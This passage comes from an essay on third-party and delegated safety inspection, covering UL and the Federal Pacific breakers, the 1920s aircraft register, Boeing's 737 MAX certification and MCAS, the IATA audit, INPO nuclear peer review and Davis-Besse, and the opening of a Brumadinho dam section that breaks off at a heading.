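Government tests suggested that wires in an insulated wall could start a fire at about twice the rated current. About 10% of the two-pole breakers Aronstein tested failed to trip at that level, but only after he had switched them on and off 500 times, so Reliance could dismiss the result. He later tested breakers from 28 homes, and 14 of the 120 two-pole breakers failed at twice the rated current or jammed. This considerably weakens Reliance's defence. The true failure rate may be lower, though, because the breakers came from owners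 who had chosen to replace their panels, at least one of them after reading about the problem.

Nobody established how many fires the breakers failed to prevent. Fire investigators look for where a fire began and what ignited it, and they seldom prove whether a breaker should have cut the power. A false pass is therefore unlikely to be discovered. UL seems to have lost little business even after this one was discovered. In 1998 manufacturers put its marks on more than 14 billion new products.

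In 1984, members of the public asked the commission for its test records, and Reliance objected. In *Reliance Electric Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1991), the D.C. Circuit blocked the release of several hundred pages until the commission explained why it considered them accurate. In 2011, the commission added a note to its 1983 statement to say that it had closed the case without deciding whether the breakers were safe.

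By then Federal Pacific had been out of the breaker business for about 25 years, but many of its breakers were still in use. Their owners had every reason to want working breakers but almost no way to tell whether they had them. Aronstein saw only two breakers trip in more than 25 years in his own home, which had another make. An electrician can check that a breaker switches on and off, but testing it under an overload takes special equipment. Aronstein thought that testing a whole panel properly would probably cost far more than replacing it.

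## Aircraft: from the insurers' register of 1921 to the Boeing 737 MAX

In the 1920s American insurers tried to do for aircraft what Lloyd's Register had done for ships. They asked Underwriters Laboratories to register planes and pilots. The scheme lasted four years and registered a few dozen of each. The federal government then took on the job, and over the following decades it let aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. Boeing employees did so for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

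### Planes, pilots and the insurers' rule

After the First World War, young aviators bought surplus military training planes and toured the country giving exhibitions and short rides. In *Aircraft Insurance*, a 1919 talk to actuaries, Cowles doubted that enough planes were in ordinary commercial use for the principles of insurance to work at all. He worked for Travelers, one of the few companies willing to try insuring them.

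His figures came from the war. American military training had killed 298 people in 869,831 flying hours, or about one every 2,900 hours. Over one six-month period, failures of the plane or its parts had caused only about 2.5% of accidents. An insurer who inspected planes but ignored pilots would therefore have missed most of the risk. Nine years later, in a paper also titled *Aircraft Insurance*, Sweeney estimated that pilots were responsible for about half of accidents, though he warned that few accidents have a single cause. If an engine stops at 3,000 feet and the pilot then misses a safe field, the accident could be blamed on either the engine or the pilot.

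Insurers knew little about the pilots they covered. They usually asked for a signed statement of experience, which nobody could verify, and some pilots overstated their flying hours or left out accidents.

In July 1920 the National Aircraft Underwriters Association, a group of insurance companies, decided to have Underwriters Laboratories (UL) inspect planes and set manufacturing standards. According to UL's *Safety Takes Flight*, the association's members agreed that from July 1921 they would insure an aircraft against fire, theft, collision, stranding or sinking only if UL had registered it. UL also registered pilots, and in August 1921 it published the first US rules for civilian aircraft.

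To register, a pilot had to give a full flying history, pass a medical examination and name two referees in aviation. Major Rudolph "Shorty" Schroeder, a former test pilot who had held several altitude records, wrote to the referees himself. Registration lasted a year, but the laboratory suspended it immediately after a crash.

Registering a plane was much easier. The owner paid a single $5 fee and supplied details such as the plane's weight, wingspan and fuel capacity. The entry lasted for the life of the plane. It identified the plane but did not show that anyone had examined it.

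The laboratory introduced a separate airworthiness certificate in 1922. An engineer inspected the plane and filled in a 17-page report. The pilot then flew it and noted the speed, oil pressure and water temperature, while the engineer watched from the ground for his own safety. The certificate was valid for twelve months. One of the first went to a flying boat owned by the millionaire Vincent Astor, whose hired pilot flew the test.

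### Why the register stayed small

Between 1921 and 1925 the laboratory registered 47 pilots and 44 planes, and certified 11 planes as airworthy. Those pilots were about 4% of the estimated 1,200 civil pilots in the country in 1921. Schroeder had recruited 33 inspectors around the country, three for every plane the laboratory certified. The $5 fees came to $220 in four years, so somebody else must have paid most of the cost.

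The American Aviation Historical Society counts 33 planes registered by the end of 1922, which leaves only 11 for the remaining years. It blames the low uptake on a lack of support from the government and manufacturers, and notes that the system was voluntary.

Sweeney's account suggests a more direct cause. The years 1919 to 1921 were disastrous for aviation insurers, some of whom paid out $2 in claims for every $1 they collected in premiums. They lost interest, and their association practically disbanded. Travelers stayed in the business but sold only liability cover, for harm to other people. Insurers had required registration only for cover on the plane itself, and after these losses hardly anyone sold that cover until 1926.

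Better inspection might have reduced the claims, but it could not have eliminated them. Rachel Madden, an archivist at Underwriters Laboratories, told the aviation journalist Christine Negroni that insurers could not stop pilots from stunt flying and had to pay when the planes crashed (*A Lesson For Boeing & the FAA*, 2019). An inspector can find a corroded boiler plate because it stays corroded until somebody repairs it, but checking a pilot's references cannot rule out reckless flying later.

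### An industry that asked for regulation

American aviation companies lobbied for compulsory government inspection, which British boiler inspection bodies had opposed for decades. In *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, Downs quotes Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, calling aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs thinks this was not quite accurate, since manufacturers distrusted one another and the aviation lobby was often divided. But the companies had good commercial reasons to want a federal law.

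Airlines lacked liability insurance, suitable aircraft, airports and marked routes, and the public did not trust them. A private register could do little about most of these problems. Night flying, for example, needed light beacons about ten miles apart and emergency landing fields about every fifty miles. Any airline could use a beacon that another had built, so no single airline had much reason to build one. Companies flying between states also wanted one set of traffic rules that bound everyone, including the reckless, uninsured pilots whose crashes frightened passengers away.

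In 1925 Congress let private companies carry airmail under contract, which put more money at stake. That autumn President Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which heard 99 witnesses and reported in just over a month. It recommended a bureau of air navigation in the Department of Commerce. William MacCracken, the general counsel of an airmail carrier, drafted much of the House bill to regulate aviation and became the first head of the new regulator.

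Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926, making the government responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, investigating accidents and running the airways, though not the airports. According to *The First Federal Aviation Regulator*, published by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the first federal body was the Aeronautics Branch, created under the Act. *Celebrating National Aviation Day*, published by the laboratory's sister organisation, UL Standards & Engagement, wrongly says that a Civil Aeronautics Board took over in 1923. The Branch made its first official airworthiness inspection on 7 December 1926 and issued its first pilot's licence, to MacCracken, on 6 April 1927. The insurers' register had closed in 1925, so for more than a year nobody did this work nationally.

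The Branch also began issuing type certificates, the first in March 1927, and had issued 287 by January 1930. Each certificate approves a design, so one examination covers every copy the factory makes, as with a laboratory test of a light switch.

Its powers had gaps. A plane that never flew in interstate commerce needed only an identification number, and Sweeney warned that it could have an official-looking number painted on it without ever having been inspected.

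Insurers came back at about the same time. Two new groups of companies entered the market in 1928, and premiums fell. Federal licences gave underwriters a starting point, but they still judged pilots for themselves. They might accept a pilot for a three-engined Fokker but not for a three-engined Ford until he had flown one for a while. Regulation was not the only reason insurers returned, since the airmail contracts and better aircraft also made aviation a more attractive risk. Still, the order of events matters for anyone who hopes that insurers will regulate a new technology before governments do, because aviation insurers tried, lost money and left, then returned once the government was licensing pilots.

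### Britain and France

In Britain, an Act of 1920 barred planes from flying without a certificate of airworthiness from the Air Ministry, except to be tested for one. Private bodies then took over part of the ministry's work, whereas the American laboratory had tried to operate without a ministry.

The British Corporation, a ship classification society founded in Glasgow to compete with Lloyd's Register, began inspecting aircraft in 1927. In February 1928 a new aircraft register was preparing to take over the annual renewal of certificates for privately owned planes, while the ministry would still examine each plane as it left the factory, according to the Evening Star's *"Lloyd's" of the Air* (1928). The organisers expected insurers to use the register as they used Lloyd's Register for ships. In 1932 the British Corporation and Lloyd's Register merged their aviation committees on the ministry's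 recommendation, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *British Corporation Register of Shipping & Aircraft, 1890-1949*.

Their role ended in 1937, when the government gave the work to a new Air Registration Board. Lloyd's Register could have helped design the board, but a minister told Parliament that the society preferred "to stand aside" and leave it to aviation interests (Hansard, 1936). The National Archives' *Records of the Air Registration Board* lists the members: four aircraft operators, four manufacturers, four insurers, a pilot, a representative of the public and four independents. Crew and passengers thus had at least two of the eighteen seats, whereas sailors had none on the Lloyd's Register committee of 1834.

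At first the ministry kept control of airliners carrying more than ten passengers, according to The Press' *Civil Aviation in Britain* (1936), so the board began with smaller aircraft, where a crash would kill fewer people. Fees from manufacturers did not cover its costs. In 1950 a minister said that the deficit had grown every year for ten years, and that the government and a group of guarantors covered it (Hansard, 1950). The board lasted until the early 1970s, when its work passed to the state's Civil Aviation Authority.

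In France, the classification society Bureau Veritas set up an aeronautics division in 1922, according to Flight Daily News. Bureau Veritas was still publishing an annual register of aircraft in the 1960s, as the catalogue entry for its *Registre aéronautique du bureau véritas* shows. These bodies lasted longer than the American register partly because they did not depend on a few insurers staying in a bad market. British law, at least, required the certificate whether or not the owner bought insurance.

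British officials also trusted manufacturers to do some of the checking. Wonders of World Aviation, a magazine of the late 1930s, describes a list of "approved firms" that could ask the ministry to accept their own reports on a design. In return, a firm had to keep proper control over its design offices and employ a test pilot the ministry considered experienced enough. American regulators later relied far more heavily on a similar arrangement.

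### How Boeing employees certify Boeing aircraft

A new airliner must meet thousands of detailed requirements. The manufacturer proposes how it will show that the design meets each one, then does the tests and calculations. Someone must then make a finding, a formal judgement that the evidence is good enough. The FAA makes some findings itself and delegates others to a unit inside the manufacturer, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. At Boeing, the unit's members are company employees, but they act for the FAA when they make a finding.

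This is delegated certification, as in shipping, but a classification society is at least a separate company from the shipowner. A Boeing engineer who judges a Boeing design works for the maker and so counts as a first party.

The FAA delegates because it lacks the staff. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take another 10,000 employees and $1.8 billion a year. The manufacturer's engineers also know the design best, and they learn of changes from the colleagues who make them, before Boeing tells the FAA.

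### MCAS

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

As first designed, MCAS would operate only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It required both a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a strong g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser must move further to have the same effect. MCAS could now move it by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far, and do so again a few seconds after the pilot corrected it. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, so a false reading from one angle sensor was now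 enough to activate MCAS in ordinary flight.

Whether that was acceptable depended on a hazard rating. Engineers rate each possible failure by its effect:

| Rating | Roughly how often the failure may occur |
|---|---|
| Major | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Once in a billion flight hours, and never from a single fault |

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. With a "catastrophic" rating, Boeing could not have let MCAS rely on one sensor. The safety of the design therefore depended on pilots reacting as Boeing assumed. Boeing kept the rating after it made MCAS more powerful.

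Boeing already had some evidence against its guess about how quickly pilots would respond. The House transportation committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not give this result to the FAA. Boeing's later simulator tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the other alarms that a broken angle sensor sets off, which would distract a real crew. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

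The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. Early in 2016, a Boeing pilot had asked those training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. Boeing wanted to spare its customers costly simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the FAA required it. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the training officials. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

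On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty angle sensor had repeatedly set off MCAS, and the crew, who had never heard of it, could not keep the nose up. FAA analysts then estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency told airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure and let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

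Delegation may not be to blame for all of this, since FAA employees working from the same documents might have accepted the same rating. Christopher Hart, who chaired an international review of the certification, found serious shortcomings but told Negroni that he would not call the system broken, given its part in two decades of very safe flying. The most convincing criticism is his panel's conclusion that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA could safely delegate a finding only if it would learn of changes that made the finding more important, and in this case it relied on Boeing to report them.

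The case also suggests that a large financial stake is not enough to make inspectors careful. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion, far more than any classification society or boiler insurer in the earlier cases had at stake. But before the crashes that loss seemed remote to Boeing, while delays and training costs were immediate. The engineers who signed the findings were salaried employees who answered to managers, and they would not bear the loss themselves.

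### Pressure on the engineers, and the reforms

Boeing surveyed its delegated staff in 2016, two years before the first crash. According to the House committee, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with complaints may have been more likely to respond, and the survey did not show that anyone had signed a false finding. But the staff's job is to tell their employer when its product fails, so even half that level of fear would be a serious problem.

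FAA staff also felt pressure. One employee said in 2020 that dealing with Boeing felt like arriving at a knife fight with toy weapons, according to a Reuters article reproduced in JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *History has an ANSWER for FAA's 3rd party inspections*.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires the FAA to approve each new member of a company's delegated unit and to give members an FAA adviser they can speak to directly. It also lets the agency fine supervisors who interfere with members. The provision closest to what went wrong with the 737 MAX requires manufacturers to disclose information about safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and to keep disclosing it when the design changes.

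An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that made interference harder, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and layoffs. A law can protect employees fairly well from a supervisor's threats, but it is much harder to prove that a small raise was retaliation.

The FAA also took back from Boeing's staff the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, which each new plane needs in addition to an approved design. From late 2019 the agency issued all the certificates for new 737 MAXs itself, and from 2022 it did the same for the 787, which had production defects. In September 2025 it gave part of the work back, with Boeing and the FAA to issue the certificates in alternate weeks. It had renewed Boeing's wider authorisation that summer for three years. Throughout this period Boeing employees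 continued to make findings about designs, the work in which the MCAS mistake had occurred.

Checking finished planes addresses errors in assembly rather than design. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 16,000 feet, and investigators found evidence that four bolts were missing. The design called for them, but nobody had put them back after work at the factory.

### A separate certifier

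After the Alaska Airlines accident, the FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, suggested that an independent non-profit might take over some critical inspections. He wanted inspectors who "don't have a paycheck that's coming from the manufacturer". Sandy Murdock, a former deputy head of the agency, had earlier proposed a body like Underwriters Laboratories, with Boeing paying for the work. He argued that the FAA should not have to hire enough specialists to keep up with Boeing.

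These proposals differ more than they seem to. Under Murdock's, the money would still come from the manufacturer, but through another organisation. An electrical laboratory has many clients and can survive losing one, but a laboratory for large American airliners would have essentially only one client, Boeing. If Boeing could choose or dismiss the certifier, the certifier might depend on Boeing more than an engineer with job protection does. To prevent this, the FAA would have to appoint the certifier and fix its fee, or pay it from a levy on manufacturers. Even the FAA's full estimate of $1.8 billion for the whole industry would have been about 2% of Boeing's 2017 revenue of $93.4 billion.

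Peter DeFazio, who led the House investigation, objected that he knew of no organisation ready to do the work, and that the FAA would have to oversee any organisation that did. He preferred that the FAA hire more inspectors. He is probably right about design work, because the few people who understand a modern flight-control system mostly work for manufacturers, and a new body would have to recruit them from there, as the FAA does. Its engineers would also be unable to assess a change that nobody told them about, which was the FAA's problem with MCAS.

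The case for a third party is stronger for inspections on the factory floor. An inspector can check that a door panel has four bolts without having designed it, and Whitaker was talking mainly about this kind of inspection. JDA, the consultancy that reproduced the Reuters article, recommends Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and praises it as a non-profit. But UL's testing business is now run for profit, and when Negroni asked in 2019 whether UL was interested, a spokeswoman declined to take part in the debate.

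### The airlines' shared audit

Airlines also check one another's safety through a private scheme unrelated to aircraft design. An airline that sells seats on a partner's flights depends on that partner for its passengers' safety and its own reputation. Airlines used to audit each partner separately, so a carrier with ten partners might face ten similar audits. In 2003 their trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), introduced a shared audit, the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA).

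Auditors spend several days examining how the airline manages flying, maintenance, crew training, cargo and security, and compare its manuals with what its staff do. The airline must correct any failures before joining the public register, and must normally repeat the audit every two years. The airline pays for the audit, so this is largely client-pays inspection, but the readers of the register have a reason to want it strict, because they would share the damage if a partner airline had a crash.

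An airline that is not on the audit's register can lose business without any government acting. It cannot be a member of IATA, and many other airlines will not sell seats on its flights. But an airline that flies only domestic routes and wants no partners can ignore the scheme. The audit also cannot reveal a fault in the aircraft's software. Ethiopian Airlines was an IATA member, and therefore on the register, when its 737 MAX crashed.

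IATA reports that in 2024 registered airlines had 0.92 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 1.70. Given the total of 46 accidents in about 40.6 million flights, these rates imply roughly 27 accidents among registered airlines and 19 among the others. The others would have had about 10 at the registered airlines' rate. The difference is about nine accidents in one year, many of them without deaths, and a few more or fewer would change the ratio considerably.

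Much of the gap in accident rates is probably due to selection, as it may have been among members of the Manchester boiler association. The airlines that want international partners tend to be larger and richer, with newer planes, better airports and stricter national regulators, so they would have fewer accidents even without an audit, and the worst airlines cannot pass one. A better test would compare each airline's record before and after its first audit with the records of similar airlines that joined later. Fatal accidents are too rare for this, so researchers would have to use lesser events such as unstable landings or engine shutdowns, which airlines report unevenly. The audit very likely does some good, because airlines with faulty training records or maintenance procedures must fix them to get on the register. But the published accident rates cannot show how many crashes this has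 prevented.

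## Nuclear power: reactor operators who inspect one another

American nuclear power companies jointly run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades their reactors. They founded it in December 1979, about nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. One bad accident could turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country, so each owner has to worry about all the others, while airlines that share an audit worry mainly about the partners whose flights they sell. INPO's teams include staff from other companies' plants, and the public does not see its grades.

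### Why the companies joined

After part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, the companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, based on well over a hundred interviews, describes appalling safety practices before the accident. Officials recalled that each company had behaved like an "island unto itself".

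The book's title sums up the change. A company could spend heavily on its own plant and still lose its business because of a careless operator in another state. The companies' main fear was probably that the government would close their plants or the public would stop tolerating them, since they had more to lose from that than from the bill for damage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the insurers' payments for Three Mile Island at about $71 million, well within the $140 million of cover then available. The companies also hoped to head off tighter federal regulation, as Fairbairn had hoped to do with boilers in Manchester.

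Every company with a licence to build or operate a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which has 22 members. According to INPO's *The Role of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (2025), it has a budget of about $110 million, mostly from dues based on how many sites and reactors each member has. Its board consists of its own chief executive and those of member companies.

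The companies INPO inspects also fund it, but a company that dislikes its grade has no rival institute to join. The average member pays about $5 million a year, so INPO can risk offending one of them. It would find it much harder to offend all of them at once, so it may be better at catching one bad operator than at challenging a habit the whole industry shares.

New companies are a weak point in the arrangement. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said in an interview (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*) that a serious event at any plant, including a newcomer's, would cause problems for the entire industry. But INPO has had little contact with some of the firms designing new reactors, many of them very small.

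### An evaluation, step by step

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a national commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. Its account, *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011), describes how an evaluation worked at the time:

1. INPO assembled a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers who joined for that inspection only. None of these peers could come from the company under inspection.
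2. The team spent two weeks analysing data that the plant had sent in advance.
3. It then spent two weeks at the plant, examining operations, maintenance, engineering and training. Inspectors watched operators in a simulator and, where possible, during a real startup or shutdown.
4. The team took a week to write its report and perhaps another to review it with INPO's president. The plant received a grade from 1, the best, to 5.
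5. At an annual conference, the president took the chief executives into a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.
6. The plant set out in writing how it would fix each problem. INPO followed up, paying most attention to the worst plants, and arranged help from other companies.

About 40% of sites were rated 1, another 40% to 50% were rated 2, and 10% to 15% were rated 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems bad enough to shut down the plant, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

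INPO still visits each site about every two years and gives it an overall numerical assessment, but it now alternates full peer reviews with visits by teams whose size depends on the plant's record. Since 2014 it has also monitored performance data between visits. By January 2026 just under 70% of stations were in the category that gets the least attention, and INPO wants to raise that share to 90% by 2030.

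The meeting of chief executives is the main source of peer pressure. One executive said it got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". The executives are hard to fool because they run reactors themselves, and they have a reason to care how the struggling plant is doing. They can also lend it their own experts.

INPO cannot revoke a reactor's licence. If a company does not respond, INPO can go to the company's chief executive and then its board, and can finally suspend its membership. INPO also undertakes to ensure that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, learns of any rule violation that a company fails to report.

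INPO earned its reputation for toughness at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Starting in December 1984, its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems, including staff asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO later condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO's criticism clearly mattered, but removing the executives took at least three years and a federal order.

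### Insurance for the plant

Reactor owners insure their property through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company they own, much as the New England mill owners did. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight, and no member has ever tried the alternative. It charges lower premiums to plants with better INPO grades. In 2011 the oil spill commission reported that NEIL's staff could view the grades but not take copies. INPO now gives NEIL copies of its evaluation reports.

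The oil spill commission thought this gave companies a "tremendous financial incentive" to follow INPO's recommendations. The argument is convincing when the insurance itself is at stake, because federal rules require each reactor site to carry at least $1.06 billion of on-site cover and only NEIL sells it. An owner that lost its cover would be in serious trouble with the regulator.

The discount for a good grade is probably a much weaker incentive. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001), written for the South Texas plant, shows a yearly premium of $1,323,600. A reactor producing 1,000 megawatts and selling its electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour would earn $960,000 a day, so even the whole premium would equal less than a day and a half of sales. A manager deciding whether to stop the reactor for an inspection has far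 more money at stake in lost output than in the discount.

The same policy let NEIL demand an additional retrospective payment of up to five times the premium, or $6,618,000. Members therefore share one another's losses, which gives each a reason to want NEIL to be strict with the others.

### Price-Anderson: every owner pays

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers harm to the public. It now provides money in several layers:

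| Source of money | Current amount |
|---|---|
| Insurance that the owner buys for the site | $500 million |
| Equal payments from the owners of all large reactors | Up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion from 95 reactors |
| Surcharge on those payments | Up to 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor |
| Anything further | Congress decides |

The owners make the shared payments only after an accident whose cost exceeds $500 million. For damage of D, each reactor's share before the surcharge is

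min((D − $500 million) / 95, $158 million).

An accident that caused $5 billion of damage would therefore cost about $47 million per reactor, and a company with ten reactors would owe $474 million even if the accident happened at another company's plant. *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2026) limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor per accident a year, so collecting the full $158 million would take seven annual instalments.

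This arrangement, which some proposals for AI would copy, gives each owner a direct financial interest in other owners' safety. But it does little to punish a careless owner, because every owner pays the same share per reactor, whatever its INPO grades and even if its own reactor was the one that failed. Losing the plant is probably a bigger deterrent.

The layers add up to about $16.3 billion. The owners pay nothing more for damage beyond that amount, so the whole industry's incentives are limited, just as an insurer's are by its capital.

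### Better performance, with several possible causes

American reactors have become much more reliable. According to industry figures in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996), unplanned automatic shutdowns fell by almost 90% between 1980 and 1995. The median capability factor, roughly the share of maximum output that a plant can produce, rose from 82.6% in 1995 to more than 93% at the end of 2024. INPO also reports that radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows, though automatic shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024.

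Capability is an imperfect measure of safety. Good maintenance raises it by reducing breakdowns, but a plant can also raise it for a while by putting off a needed shutdown.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out that federal rules and enforcement also became tougher after 1979. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, credits the progress of the previous 20 years to the companies, the NRC, INPO and a change in the NRC's approach to risk. Unlike the Manchester boiler association, INPO has every owner as a member, so there are no American reactors outside it for comparison.

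Rees sees INPO as a powerful force for change, and the episode at Peach Bottom supports him. INPO very likely deserves some of the credit, but these figures cannot show how much. A more informative test would be whether plants with poor grades later had more trouble than plants with good ones, but outsiders would need the grades to run it.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 inspectors found that acid had eaten a hole most of the way through the reactor vessel's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The vessel is the steel container that holds the core and its cooling water under pressure. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the hole measured about 4 by 5 inches and went 6 inches deep, through the structural steel to a stainless steel lining. The lining was three eighths of an inch thick and was designed to resist corrosion, not to hold back the pressure. If it had burst, cooling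 water would have escaped and the plant would have depended on its emergency systems.

Operators add boric acid to the cooling water to help control the reactor. Metal parts in the lid had cracked and let some of this water seep out. The water evaporated, and the acid it left behind corroded the steel.

An NRC team concluded that signs of the corrosion had been present since at least 1998. Boric acid and particles of corroded metal clogged filters in a radiation monitor, and acid deposits built up on the air coolers, according to an NRC brochure, *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, includes a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid that the NRC's resident inspector had seen in 2000.

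The NRC also had a chance to act just before the discovery, when it suspected leaks. The owner, FirstEnergy, argued that shutting down before its planned February maintenance would be costly and might cause power shortages. The NRC let the plant run for a few more weeks, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*.

If INPO was visiting every two years, as it was a decade later, its teams had probably been to Davis-Besse at least once since 1998. Because the grades are secret, outsiders can't easily check whether those teams had marked the plant down. An NRC task force concluded that the event was preventable and that the NRC, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up on experience elsewhere. Sharing such experience is one of INPO's main jobs. In INPO's defence, only two similar cases had occurred before, both in 1987.

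After the damage was done, INPO wrote a frank but confidential report on the corrosion. The public learned of the report only because somebody leaked it to the New York Times that November. According to *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002), INPO blamed the company for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other companies might be doing the same.

### Secret grades and public ones

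People who live near a reactor cannot find out its INPO grade, although the executives of rival companies and the insurer can. Members must not distribute INPO's reports outside their organisations and should avoid using them in lawsuits. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough rigour and asked whether industry funding compromises INPO's impartiality. INPO cannot easily rebut the charge of leniency while the evidence is private.

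INPO replies that secrecy makes people more candid. An operator might not tell an inspector that the crew skips a step if the admission could appear in a newspaper or a court case. Chief executives might also fight a low grade much harder if shareholders would see it.

The NRC's public ratings offer some support for this. In its assessments for 2025, the NRC placed 90 of 95 reactors in the top of five categories and the other five in the second (Nuclear News, *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors*, 2026). The ratings identify those five, which include both reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee, but show almost nothing about how the other 90 compare. In 2011, INPO gave its top grade to only about 40% of sites. The comparison is loose, because the NRC checks whether plants meet federal requirements while INPO measures them against a higher standard. Even so, secrecy may be part of the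 reason INPO can draw finer distinctions.

Encouraging candour is a stronger reason to keep interviews and recent reports private than to keep every grade secret for ever. INPO could, for example, publish each plant's overall grade after ten years. Few operators would withhold information for fear of a single number appearing a decade later, and researchers could then test whether the grades had predicted trouble.

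Both overseers now want to spend less time on plants that seem to be doing well. INPO redesigned its monitoring from 2020 partly to reduce the burden on strong performers. In 2026 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked its commissioners to approve changes to reactor inspections, partly in response to a presidential order to "reduce unnecessary burdens". Concentrating on the worst plants is sensible if the overseers know which ones they are, but they did not recognize Davis-Besse as one of them. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists said in 2002 that the NRC had conceded that part of the problem was its own neglect of the plant, which it had given little attention for several years because other plants seemed to need it more.

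## Brumadinho: a dam declared stable four months before it collapsed

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho and killed about 270 people. Four months earlier the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, the German inspection group that grew out of a boiler owners' association, had declared the dam stable. The subsidiary was working for the dam's owner, the mining company Vale. Unlike the overseers of Davis-Besse, who failed to recognise the danger there, TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated that the dam had a very small safety margin.

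### How a solid dam turns to liquid

Tailings, usually a wet mixture of sand and finer particles, are what is left after a mine crushes its ore and removes the metal. The mine pumps them into a reservoir behind a tailings dam and raises the dam as the reservoir fills. In the upstream method, each new section of the dam stands partly on the tailings behind the previous section. This method needs less building material than others, but the tailings become part of the dam's foundation.

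Dam I at the Córrego do Feijão mine dated from 1976, and Vale acquired it in 2001. It was 86 metres high and 720 metres long at the top, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Justiça inicia audiências sobre rompimento de barragem em Brumadinho* (2026). Four engineers investigated the collapse for Vale. Their *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) describes a steep upstream dam, raised ten times over 37 years, with little drainage inside. Vale stopped adding tailings in July 2016, but the water level near the foot of the dam stayed high. The tailings were more than half iron, so they weighed over two and a half times as much as the same volume of water.

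Loose, wet tailings hold together mainly through friction between the grains. The friction depends on how hard the grains press on one another, which is the weight above them minus the share of it that the water carries. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weight exerts a pressure of 300 kilopascals, the water carries 100 and the coefficient of friction is 0.6. The strength is then

0.6 × (300 − 100) = 120 kilopascals.

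If the grains shift and pack more tightly, they squeeze the water between them. If the water cannot escape fast enough, it carries more of the weight. At a water pressure of 250 kilopascals, the strength falls to 0.6 × 50 = 30 kilopascals, a quarter of what it was, and the tailings begin to flow. Engineers call this liquefaction, and it can happen without an earthquake. At Dam I, iron oxide had probably also bonded the grains together, which made the tailings stiff but brittle, so they could barely move for years and then fail suddenly.

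### The factor of safety

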